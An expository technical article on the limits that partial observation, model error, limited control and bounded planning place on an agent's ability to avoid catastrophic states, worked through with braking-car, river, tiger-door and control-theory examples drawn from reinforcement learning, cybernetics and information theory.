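# How partial observation, model error, limited control and limited planning bound an agent's ability to avoid catastrophe

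## The decision problem and its four limits

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and then acts on them, such as a driver, a thermostat or a chess program. Many agents estimate what would follow from each available action and take the one with the best expected result. Such an agent can still fail to avoid catastrophe, because it may not see enough of the situation, its predictions may be wrong, its actions may be too weak to change the outcome, or it may not be able to plan far enough ahead in the time it has. Researchers in cybernetics, control theory and computer science have measured each of these limits, and most of them use the same few concepts.

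### States, actions and rewards

When a car approaches a stationary obstacle on a straight road, two numbers describe its situation, the distance to the obstacle and the speed. Together they make up the state, meaning everything about the present that matters for what happens next. The driver chooses an action, here a pressure on the brake pedal. The state changes, the driver receives a reward, and the cycle starts again. The reward is a number that scores the last step, perhaps a small plus for progress and a large minus for a crash. Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well in this loop.

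The standard formal version of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted future rewards:

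V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.99, a loss 100 steps ahead still counts for about 37% of its size. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.003%, so the agent effectively ignores it. The discount factor therefore sets a planning horizon, which is how far ahead consequences still count. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 100 steps in the first case and 10 in the second. Other planners look ahead only a set number of steps.

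Real agents rarely see the whole state. A driver in fog knows his speed but not what stands 50 m ahead. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers such cases by adding observations. In state s, the agent receives observation o with probability O(o | s). It cannot see s, so it has to act on its history of observations. Its belief state b(s) is the probability it assigns to each state s, given its past actions and observations.

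To predict, the agent also needs a world model, an estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) of the true transition rule. In a small world, it can build one by counting. Luo and colleagues divide the number of times action a in state s led to s′ by the number of times the agent tried a in s. The usual measure of model error is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities. If the model assigns zero probability to a car skidding on an icy bend and the true probability is 0.1, the error there is 0.1.

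More data will not always remove this error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems facing an agent inside the world it acts on, points out that the agent is smaller than its environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The agent's set of candidate models then excludes the true world, and such a set is called a misspecified model class.

Researchers often score a learning agent by its regret, the shortfall of its reward against some reference policy over T steps:

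Regret(T) = E[total reward of the reference policy] − E[total reward of the agent]

The reference is usually the best possible policy. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) instead uses a mentor, who may not be optimal, and starts the mentor and the agent from the same state. The shared starting state matters because some earlier work compares the two only on states the agent has reached, which can hide irreversible mistakes. By that measure, an agent that has driven off a cliff performs perfectly from then on, because every policy does equally badly at the bottom.

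### Catastrophic states, dead ends and traps

A catastrophic state is a state of the lowest value that the agent cannot leave. For the car, that state is a wreck. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly later.

By the time of the crash, though, the agent can usually no longer prevent it. A dead end is a state that is not yet catastrophic but from which no policy can avoid catastrophe. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, looked for dead ends in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. A patient in a dead end will die whatever treatments follow. Their method gives a reward of −1 for a transition to death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The best attainable value of a state is then the negative of the lowest achievable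 probability of death, and it equals −1 if and only if the state is a dead end.

On the same scale, the safe set contains the states where the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe is 0, because at least one policy avoids catastrophic states forever. When outcomes are partly random, many states lie between the safe set and the dead ends, and good decisions can reduce the risk there but not remove it. Fatemi and colleagues also define "rescue" states, from which recovery is reachable with certainty. This is a stricter condition, since a patient whom doctors could keep alive indefinitely but never cure would be in the safe set but not in a rescue state. An agent in the safe set can stay there because at every step some action keeps it clear of the dead ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses this property to correct an agent's actions before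 it leaves the set. Control theory has methods for computing the safe set when the dynamics are known.

Dead ends are easily confused with states that are merely close to disaster. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) defines "danger states" as those from which the agent can reach a catastrophe in a small number of steps. A car parked at the edge of a quay is in a danger state because driving forward would put it in the water, but it is safe as long as nobody does so. By contrast, a car that needs 40 m to brake and has only 39 m of road left may be more than three seconds from impact, but braking can no longer save it.

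How far ahead an agent has to plan depends on the kind of catastrophe it faces. *Trial without Error* (2017), which studies human overseers who step in when a game-playing agent is about to do something disastrous, calls some catastrophes "locally avoidable". In the video game Pong, for example, looking one step ahead is enough, because the agent can move its paddle upwards just before the paddle would enter a forbidden zone. An agent driving a car at speed has to look much further ahead.

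A trap is a set of states that an agent cannot leave and in which the value it can attain is permanently lower. Catastrophic states are the extreme case. A simple example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem that Plaut and colleagues use, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that learns only by trying actions cannot guarantee a good result here, however clever it is.

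### Average reward and the probability of catastrophe

Suppose a trip earns 100 if the driver arrives on time, 99 if he arrives late and −900 if he crashes. A cautious driver is always late, so he averages 99. A fast driver arrives on time in 999 trips out of 1,000 and crashes in one, so he also averages 99 (99.9 minus 0.9). Both have the same regret per trip against a perfect driver, but only the fast driver ever crashes. Average reward and the probability of catastrophe are different measures of a decision's quality, and a bound on one may imply little about the other.

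*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs, whereas standard learning theory uses their sum. The difference grows over a long run. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 10,000 steps is within 0.1% of perfect on average, but its chance of surviving all of them is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

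The usual guarantee in learning theory, that average regret goes to zero as the number of steps T grows, does not fix this. If the risk per step is 1/√T, the average risk vanishes as T grows, but the expected number of catastrophes (if they could repeat) is √T, and the probability of survival falls towards zero. A risk of 1/T² per step would be low enough, because the total risk is then at most 1/T. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero.

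One natural reply is that the reward function is at fault, and that a large enough penalty for catastrophe would bring the two measures together. This is partly right. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an example with four states in which every step costs 1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs only 1, like any other step, the reward-maximising policy goes there every time, since that is the quickest way to stop paying. With a penalty above 2 it goes to the goal every time. They also derive a penalty that suffices in general:

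penalty threshold = (R_min − R_max) · D/C

Here R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest expected time to reach an end state under any policy that eventually reaches one. C, called controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. In the four-state example, the formula gives −2. As C approaches 0, the required penalty grows without limit, so a designer must know how much control the agent has to set the penalty in advance.

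A penalty also has to appear in the agent's experience. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) gives the example of a speeding car, which earns more reward by arriving sooner and rarely meets a slippery road. An agent needs more samples before its estimate of the return reflects a failure if that failure is rarer. With a failure chance of 1 in 1,000 per step, about 95% of 50-step runs contain no failure, and an agent that judges by those runs will conclude that speeding earns more reward.

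Maximising reward can still lead an agent to avoid catastrophe. The fast driver above would score worse if a crash also took away the rewards of all his later trips. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows that an agent with no built-in aversion to risk can act cautiously near a failure it cannot undo, because failure would end its future gains. The same agent may gamble if its situation is getting worse and the safe action would only delay ruin. Whether maximising reward makes an agent careful therefore depends on how much later reward it stands to lose and how far ahead it counts rewards.

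Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a related criticism of theory in general, that results comparing an agent with the optimum cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value, typically far lower, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below baseline value, while an agent that undoes most of what people have built falls most of the way to orthogonal value. Their "catastrophic performance" is a matter of degree and does not require a state that the agent cannot leave, so an agent could perform catastrophically without ever entering a catastrophic state as defined above.

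### The four limits in a braking car

The car on the straight road is simple enough to show all four limits in one inequality. Let it travel at speed v with brakes that give a constant deceleration a. It needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers v²/(2a) metres. If the driver first thinks for t seconds, the car covers another vt metres at full speed. It is safe only if the distance d at which the driver sees the obstacle satisfies

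d ≥ vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that give 5 m/s², the braking term is 400/10 = 40 m. This term is the limit of control, because even a driver with perfect sight, a perfect model and instant reactions cannot stop in less than 40 m. For this driver, the dead ends are the combinations of speed v and distance d before the crash where d < v²/(2a), and the safe set is the combinations where d ≥ v²/(2a).

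Thinking for half a second adds 10 m and raises the requirement to 50 m. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) cites reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds for human drivers and averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.54, for Google's and Mercedes-Benz's autonomous cars in California. At 20 m/s, a mean reaction time of 0.9 seconds adds 18 m, so a car that sees 58 m ahead has just enough room to stop if it reacts in the mean time. But reaction times vary, and if they fall about equally on either side of the mean, the car hits the obstacle about half the time.

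At higher speeds, processing accounts for a smaller share of the stopping distance, because the distance travelled during processing grows with v and the braking distance with v². *Indy Autonomous Challenge* (2022) reports that a race car at 300 km/h travels about 17 m during 200 milliseconds of processing. Braking from that speed at the 14 m/s² the paper assumes would take nearly 250 m.

An agent can plan badly by looking too short a time ahead, as well as by thinking too slowly. Suppose a driver reacts instantly but considers only the next second of consequences. At 20 m/s, he does not foresee a crash until the obstacle is 20 m away, and with full braking he still hits it at about 14 m/s.

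If the driver instead thinks instantly but sees only 30 m ahead, he hits the obstacle at √(400 − 300) = 10 m/s, because braking over a distance x reduces the speed to √(v² − 2ax). He would hit it at the same speed if he saw it from 40 m away but spent half a second thinking, since that also leaves 30 m for braking. A driver who knows he can see only 30 m can protect himself by slowing down. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) builds this into a controller as a "safe speed", the highest speed from which the car can still stop within the available distance. For 30 m and these brakes, the safe speed is about 17.3 m/s, or 15 m/s if the driver needs half a second to think.

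Model error, by contrast, does harm only through the choices that rest on it. Suppose the brakes give 4 m/s² but the driver's model has 5. He sees the obstacle from far away, calculates that he needs 40 m to stop, and starts to brake at 40 m. He hits it at √(400 − 320), or about 8.9 m/s. The same brakes would have stopped him if he had started at 50 m, so he left the safe set because he relied on the wrong number. The opposite mistake does much less harm. A driver who believes 4 when the truth is 5 brakes at 50 m, stops 10 m short and loses a little time. An error measure that treats the two mistakes alike will not show which of them leads to a crash.

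The driver can also be wrong about himself. If the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² but he will press only hard enough for 4, a plan to start braking at 40 m ends in the same impact at 8.9 m/s, even though his model of the car is perfect. Self-prediction here means predicting one's own future actions. Another line of research uses the term for an agent's prediction of its next internal state, the summary of experience on which it bases its actions.

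At a given speed, the shortfalls in distance add up. A driver at 20 m/s who sees 40 m ahead and needs 40 m to stop can just avoid an obstacle. Fog shortens his view by 10 m, and the half-second of thought and the weaker brakes each add 10 m to his stopping distance. With all three, he sees 30 m, needs 60 m and hits the obstacle at about 15.5 m/s. The impact speeds from the separate shortfalls do not add, and the relative sizes of the shortfalls change with v. At 40 m/s, the half-second adds 20 m and the weaker brakes add 40 m.

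*Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2017) proved a more general version for a vehicle that makes its next plan while it carries out the last one. The vehicle stays safe if it starts with a safe plan, all obstacles stand still, and its sensors reach as far as it could travel at top speed during one braking manoeuvre and two planning cycles. The second cycle is needed because an obstacle may come into range just after planning has begun, and the vehicle cannot account for it until the next cycle. To allow for model error, the vehicle enlarges the region it expects to pass through by a bound on the gap between the planning model and its real motion.

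The fuller theorem in *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2018) requires additional sensor range equal to twice the largest error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The paper's Segway robot moves at up to 1.25 m/s, plans for 0.5 seconds and stops within 0.625 m. For this robot, the simple inequality requires a sensor range of 1.25 m, while the theorem requires about 1.9 m plus the position term. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a robot with a shorter range might still be safe.

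In these results, the vehicle's sensing range must cover the distance it travels while planning and braking, plus a margin for error. This condition works because every error has a known bound and a stopped vehicle among motionless obstacles is safe. Later theorems address how far the condition holds for agents that have no such safe resting state or that know only the probabilities of their errors.

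## What no controller can prevent: results from 1956 to 2004

Every controller has limited influence over its surroundings and receives limited information about them. Like the driver of the braking car, it therefore faces limits that a better model or more time to think cannot remove. The first general result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation in animals and machines, and can be proved by counting alone.

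### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, and the regulator responds to it by selecting a column. The regulator's goal is to keep the resulting outcome within an acceptable set, such as the blood volumes at which an animal survives.

Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column. If the regulator always gives the same response, then, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Suppose there are 10 disturbances and 3 responses. The regulator has to give the same response to at least 4 of the disturbances, because 3 responses used 3 times each cover only 9. Those 4 cells lie in one column, where all the outcomes differ, so at least 4 different outcomes will occur. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least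 r/c outcomes. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In the example, that is 3.32 − 1.58 = 1.74 bits. Better foresight would not help, because the regulator in this game already knows the disturbance and the whole table.

Four outcomes do no harm if all four are acceptable, but the same counting also limits the chance of survival. If only one outcome is acceptable, each of the three responses can produce it for at most one disturbance, so the regulator survives at most 3 of the 10. If the disturbances are equally likely, it fails at least 70% of the time with one acceptable outcome and at least 10% of the time with three. With four, the bound allows complete safety, though a particular table may still prevent it.

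Ashby also put the law in terms of communication, stating that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel from disturbance to response. In one of his exercises, a ship's telegraph can set one of nine speeds every five seconds, and its wheel can set one of 50 rudder positions every second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits per second. Ships steered this way are normally safe, which implies that gusts, traffic and shoals do not normally require more than that.

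The assumption that no outcome repeats within a column is strong. A tortoise's shell, for example, turns many different blows into the same harmless result without any response from the tortoise. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the bound falls to r/(kc). With k = 4, the bound in the example is 10/12, which rules out nothing. Ashby writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment", which is true of the counting, but only observation can show what table a real environment has. The game also lasts a single round, so it leaves out cases where one response changes which responses will work later.

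### Controllability and observability

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced two yes-or-no tests for control systems. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if the record of its inputs and outputs is enough to work out its state. A clock behind glass is observable but not controllable, and an oven with a heating dial but no thermometer is the reverse.

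Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), define controllability and observability in a way that allows for chance. A system is perfectly controllable from a state if, for every target state, at least one action reaches it with certainty. It is perfectly observable if no two states can produce the same reading. If a system has both properties, a controller can put it in any state.

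Kálmán's test for controllability does not show whether an agent can stay safe, because it allows inputs of any strength and lets the system pass through any state on the way to its target. A car that is 39 m from a wall and needs 40 m to stop still passes the test, because its equations of motion let it roll through the wall and then reverse to any spot the driver chooses. Kálmán's controllability also differs from the controllability C in Nangue Tasse and colleagues' penalty formula.

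Controllability is not necessary for safety either, since the parts of a system that an agent cannot influence may settle on their own. Control theorists call a system stabilisable if its inputs can steady every part that would not settle on its own. Many later results, such as *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026), assume only this weaker property.

### Finding the safe set by deletion

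To find out where an agent can stay safe, one has to look at the states it passes through. A set of states is controlled invariant if every state in it has an action that is certain to lead back into the set. The safe set is the largest controlled invariant set without a catastrophic state. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's work of 1991 for another common name, the viability kernel. When the number of states is finite, a simple procedure finds it:

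1. Start with all the states that are not catastrophic.
2. Delete every state that has no action certain to lead to a remaining state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

An example is a rowing boat above a waterfall. The river has five lanes, numbered from the near bank, and five rows, numbered upstream from the fall. At each step the current carries the boat down one row, and the rower can keep his lane or move one lane to either side. From lane 1 he can step onto the bank, where he is permanently safe. If he is still on the water when he leaves row 1, he goes over the fall.

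The first pass deletes lanes 2 to 5 of row 1, because only a boat in lane 1 can still land. The second pass deletes lanes 3 to 5 of row 2, because every move from there leads to a cell that the first pass deleted. The table shows which pass deletes each cell.

| | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 | Lane 4 | Lane 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Row 4 | safe | safe | safe | safe | 4 |
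| Row 3 | safe | safe | safe | 3 | 3 |
| Row 2 | safe | safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 1 | safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A fifth pass deletes nothing. Ten of the 25 cells are dead ends. The earliest is lane 5 of row 4, where a boat needs five strokes to land but has time for only four. A rower who looks only two steps ahead first notices the fall in row 2, where three of the five lanes are already dead ends. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) uses a similar procedure that deletes pairs of states and actions as well as states. It likewise separates states that can avoid failure for one more step from states that can avoid it forever.

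Stopping the procedure early is dangerous because some unsafe states still look safe. After two passes, these include the two dead ends in row 3 and the one in row 4. Each intermediate set contains the states from which the agent can avoid catastrophe for a certain number of steps, so it includes every safe state but may also include unsafe ones. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* points out that any controlled invariant set found by other means lies inside the safe set, so it can err only by leaving out safe states.

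When positions and speeds vary continuously, a computer has to divide them into a grid, which adds further error. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes that the procedure then ends after finitely many passes, and that under certain technical conditions its result lies inside the true set. However, a widely used algorithm by Patrick Saint-Pierre generally includes some points that are not viable, according to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), though their share shrinks as the grid gets finer. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a finite grid can label unsafe states safe, and offers a method that errs only by labeling safe states unsafe. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with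 the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows the transition rule and sees its state, but even then a little randomness can empty the safe set. Suppose each stroke towards the bank has a 1% chance of slipping, which leaves the boat in its lane. Every cell on the water now carries some risk of going over, so the procedure deletes all 25 and leaves only the bank. Yet the rower in lane 1 of row 5 goes over only if five strokes in a row slip, a chance of 1 in 10 billion. In lane 5 of the same row, a single slip is fatal, so the chance of going over is about 4.9%. In an environment like this, the safe set is no longer a useful guide, and one has to calculate the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe for each state.

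### What a bit of information is worth

The rower needs no information about his position, because he lands from every cell in the original safe set if he always rows towards the near bank. In other systems, the controller must observe before it acts. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) bounds how much that observation can help.

They measure success by the fall in entropy, the uncertainty about the system's state in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of 32 states has an entropy of 5 bits, and a system whose state is certain has none. Let X be the state before the controller acts, C its action and X′ the state afterwards. The bound is

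H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C)

Here H is entropy, and B is the largest drop in entropy that a blind controller (one whose action does not depend on the state) can achieve from any starting distribution. I(X; C) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the state. It measures how much of the controller's observation affected its action.

The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper considers each of the controller's actions separately. When the controller chooses a given action, it does exactly what a blind controller committed to that action would do, starting from a narrower range of states. Entropy therefore falls by at most B for each action, and by at most B on average over all actions. Knowing which action the controller chose already reduces uncertainty about the initial state by I(X; C) bits on average, so the total reduction is at most B + I(X; C).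 Someone who does not know the action is on average at least as uncertain about the final state, so H(X′) cannot fall by more than that total.

Their simplest case is a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, so B = 0. A controller that sees the switch can always turn it off, which removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gathers 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, and the switch ends up on 10% of the time.

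*Proof Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that one bit of observation can improve the result by more than one bit. In one example, the state and the action are both strings of five binary digits. If the action matches the state, the result is 00000. Otherwise, the result is a random choice among the other 31 strings. Suppose the state is one of two strings with equal probability. A blind controller guesses right half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5. A controller that receives one bit about the state always guesses right and brings the entropy to 0, an improvement of about 3.5 bits over the blind controller. The theorem still holds, because B refers to the best possible starting distribution, not the actual one. Here B is 0, since a blind controller that starts from a known state can always match it. If the agent survives only when the result is 00000,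 that one bit raises its chance of survival from 50% to 100%.

Information does not guarantee control, either. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a companion post, considers a policy that sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one. Its actions carry full information about the state, but they never match the string. The theorem only limits what a controller can do with its information. Unlike the good regulator theorem, it does not describe the best controller.

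A more serious gap for avoiding catastrophe is that low entropy does not guarantee safety. A car that is certain to be wrecked has an entropy of 0. Touchette and Lloyd call limiting entropy only a prerequisite for control. The bound therefore matters to survival when few states are acceptable and the agent has to narrow a wide range of possibilities down to them.

### The data-rate theorem

One such case is a system that drifts away from its target unless something holds it there. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to a chaotic system in which small uncertainties about the state grow by a factor of 2^λ at each step. If the system stays chaotic under every available action, the controller must gather at least λ_min bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing, where λ_min is the smallest λ that any action allows.

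For linear systems, in which the next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the input, control theorists found the exact requirement. Take a deviation x that doubles at each step, with a correction u:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

Suppose the controller's only information is that x lies in an interval of width 2. If it receives nothing more, the interval doubles at each step and is 2,048 wide after ten. If it receives one bit per step, the bit can identify which half of the interval contains x. This halves the width, but the dynamics double it again, so it is still 2 after ten steps. With two bits per step, the width halves at each step and falls to about 0.002 after ten. To bring the deviation to zero, the controller therefore needs more than one bit per step on average. A signal with three possible values, which carries about 1.58 bits, is enough because the interval then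 shrinks by a third at each step.

The general version is the data-rate theorem:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over all i with |λᵢ| ≥ 1

R is the number of bits per step, and the λᵢ, the system's eigenvalues, are the factors by which its independent components grow. Components that shrink by themselves require no bits. If one component doubles and another triples at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits a more general version of the theorem to Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter (2004), and its counterpart for systems subject to random noise to Girish Nair and Robin Evans (2004). Limits of this type apply to every controller that acts only on present and past data, and *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) explicitly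 includes controllers based on reinforcement learning and deep learning.

Stability in these theorems is weaker than safety. Suppose an unknown shock of up to 1 in either direction hits the doubling system at every step. Two bits per step can hold the deviation within 2, and three bits can hold it within about 1.33. If the system breaks at a deviation of 1.5, two bits can keep it stable, but some sequence of shocks will break it.

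Random noise without an upper limit makes the difference larger. Nair and Evans's criterion is that the mean squared deviation stays bounded. If a controller removes everything but the latest shock at each step, and the shocks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the mean squared deviation stays at 1 forever. If the system breaks at a deviation of 5, the risk per step is about 1 in 1.7 million, but the chance of surviving 10 million steps is about 0.3%.

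The basic theorem also assumes an exact model and an error-free channel. If the growth factor lies between 1.8 and 2.2, a deviation that the controller knows to be exactly 1 can become anything from 1.8 to 2.2, and more bits about the current deviation cannot remove that uncertainty. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies the rates that such systems need. For a noisy channel, Anant Sahai and Mitter showed in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* that stabilization depends on anytime capacity, a stricter measure than ordinary channel capacity, because the deviation keeps growing until a correction arrives.

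No single theorem carries over to nonlinear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* emphasises that holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it inside a set and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, although similar methods solve all three in the linear case. Many environments also have no steady growth rate. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, for example, one bit of information before the first choice would decide the outcome, and no amount of information afterwards would help.

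The linear theory also assumes that the controller can apply corrections of any size. Suppose instead that u cannot exceed 1 in either direction, and that there are no shocks. A deviation of exactly 1 doubles to 2, and a full correction brings it back to 1. A deviation of 1.1 doubles to 2.2, and the best the controller can do is reduce it to 1.2, followed by 1.4 and 1.8 on the next two steps. The controller therefore cannot stop any deviation beyond 1 from growing, whatever the data rate. If the system breaks only at 100, a deviation of 1.1 will break it after ten steps, even if the controller has perfect information and always applies the full correction.

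## Acting without seeing the full state: 1965 to 2022

An agent with all the control it needs can still run into catastrophe because it does not know which state it is in. In 1965 the control theorist Karl Johan Åström showed how such an agent can plan. It treats its belief state as the state of a new decision process, which it can observe completely. The agent loses nothing by planning this way, because two histories that lead to the same belief have the same prospects, so the same action is best after both.

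The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum gives the probability that the action leads to each new state s′. O(o | s′) then weights that probability by how likely the state was to produce the observation, and dividing by N, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that the update requires full knowledge of P and O, so an agent with a wrong model will also have wrong probabilities for its current state.

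Beliefs vary continuously, so an agent cannot calculate the best action for each one separately. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed in 1973 that it does not have to if it plans for a fixed number of steps. A plan is then a tree that gives a first action and, for every possible observation, the next action. The value of a plan is the average of its values in the individual states, weighted by the agent's belief in each state, so it is a linear function of the belief. The best attainable value is the highest of finitely many such functions. But the number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and about 14 million for four. Most of these are never the best choice, and an algorithm can discard them, but the number that remain can still grow very fast.

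### The tiger problem

Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra illustrated this kind of planning in 1998 with a small example. An agent faces two doors, and a tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time.

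Each signal changes the odds by a factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and a signal for the other side cancels it, so only the net number of signals matters. The table shows what happens if the agent listens until it has a given net number of signals for one side and then opens the other door.

| Net signals | Chance of the tiger | Average number of listens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.0 | −7.5 |
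| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.55% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 0.00009% | 11.4 | −1.4 |

An agent that plays once and maximises expected reward opens a door when it has heard three more signals favouring that door than the other, which leaves a 0.55% chance of meeting the tiger. Reducing that chance to below one in a million takes a lead of eight signals, and by then the total penalty for listening exceeds the reward for opening the right door.

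In the original problem, the game restarts after each door, so an agent that maximises its reward per step does better to stop at two signals (about 1.08 per step) than at three (about 0.98), because it opens doors more often. Stopping at two is the right choice if opening the tiger's door only subtracts 100 from the reward. But if the tiger is fatal, an agent that stops at two signals has a 4.7% chance of surviving 100 doors, compared with 58% for one that stops at three.

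These figures assume that the agent knows how accurate its hearing is. Suppose it believes it hears correctly 85% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. At two net signals it calculates a risk of 3.0%, while the actual risk is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%, and opening the door loses 7.1 on average. More caution helps less than the agent expects. At eight net signals, it believes the risk is below one in a million, but the actual risk is about 1 in 880. It would need 17 net signals to bring the actual risk below one in a million.

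Bayes' rule does not correct this mistake, because the calculation assumes the 85% is correct. The agent could find the error by checking how often two successive signals agree, which should happen 74.5% of the time with the better hearing and 58% with the worse. But it would need dozens of pairs to distinguish the two with any confidence, and it opens a door after three or four listens on average.

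Wrongly assuming that the signals are independent can do more damage. If an echo makes every growl seem to come from the wrong side on 15% of nights, and hearing is perfect on the others, a single signal is still right 85% of the time. But even when eight signals from the same night agree, there is a 15% chance that the tiger is on the other side.

### Why good plans are hard to find

The best plan in the tiger problem only requires the agent to count. In larger problems, a hidden state makes planning much harder. According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026), a computer can find the best plan in time proportional to K⁴ if the state is visible and there are at most K states, K actions and K steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon with hidden states is PSPACE-complete, which means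 it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

Their proof turns logical formulas into decision problems. Each formula is a list of m clauses, and each clause requires at least one of several true-or-false variables to have a particular value. The environment secretly picks one clause at random, and the agent sets the variables one by one without learning which clause was picked. If violating that clause kills the agent (the original proof uses a cost), the agent can be certain of surviving only if its settings satisfy all m clauses. Any method for finding such settings would also solve the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. In the full version, chance sets some of the variables, and the agent sees their values before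 it sets the next ones. Its plan then has to work for every sequence of values that chance might produce, which raises the difficulty to PSPACE.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that the 1987 proof rules out finding a nearly optimal plan efficiently only when the allowed error is exponentially small, because a flawed plan may fail for just one of very many sequences. But Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2001 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a plan within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one, unless complexity classes that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

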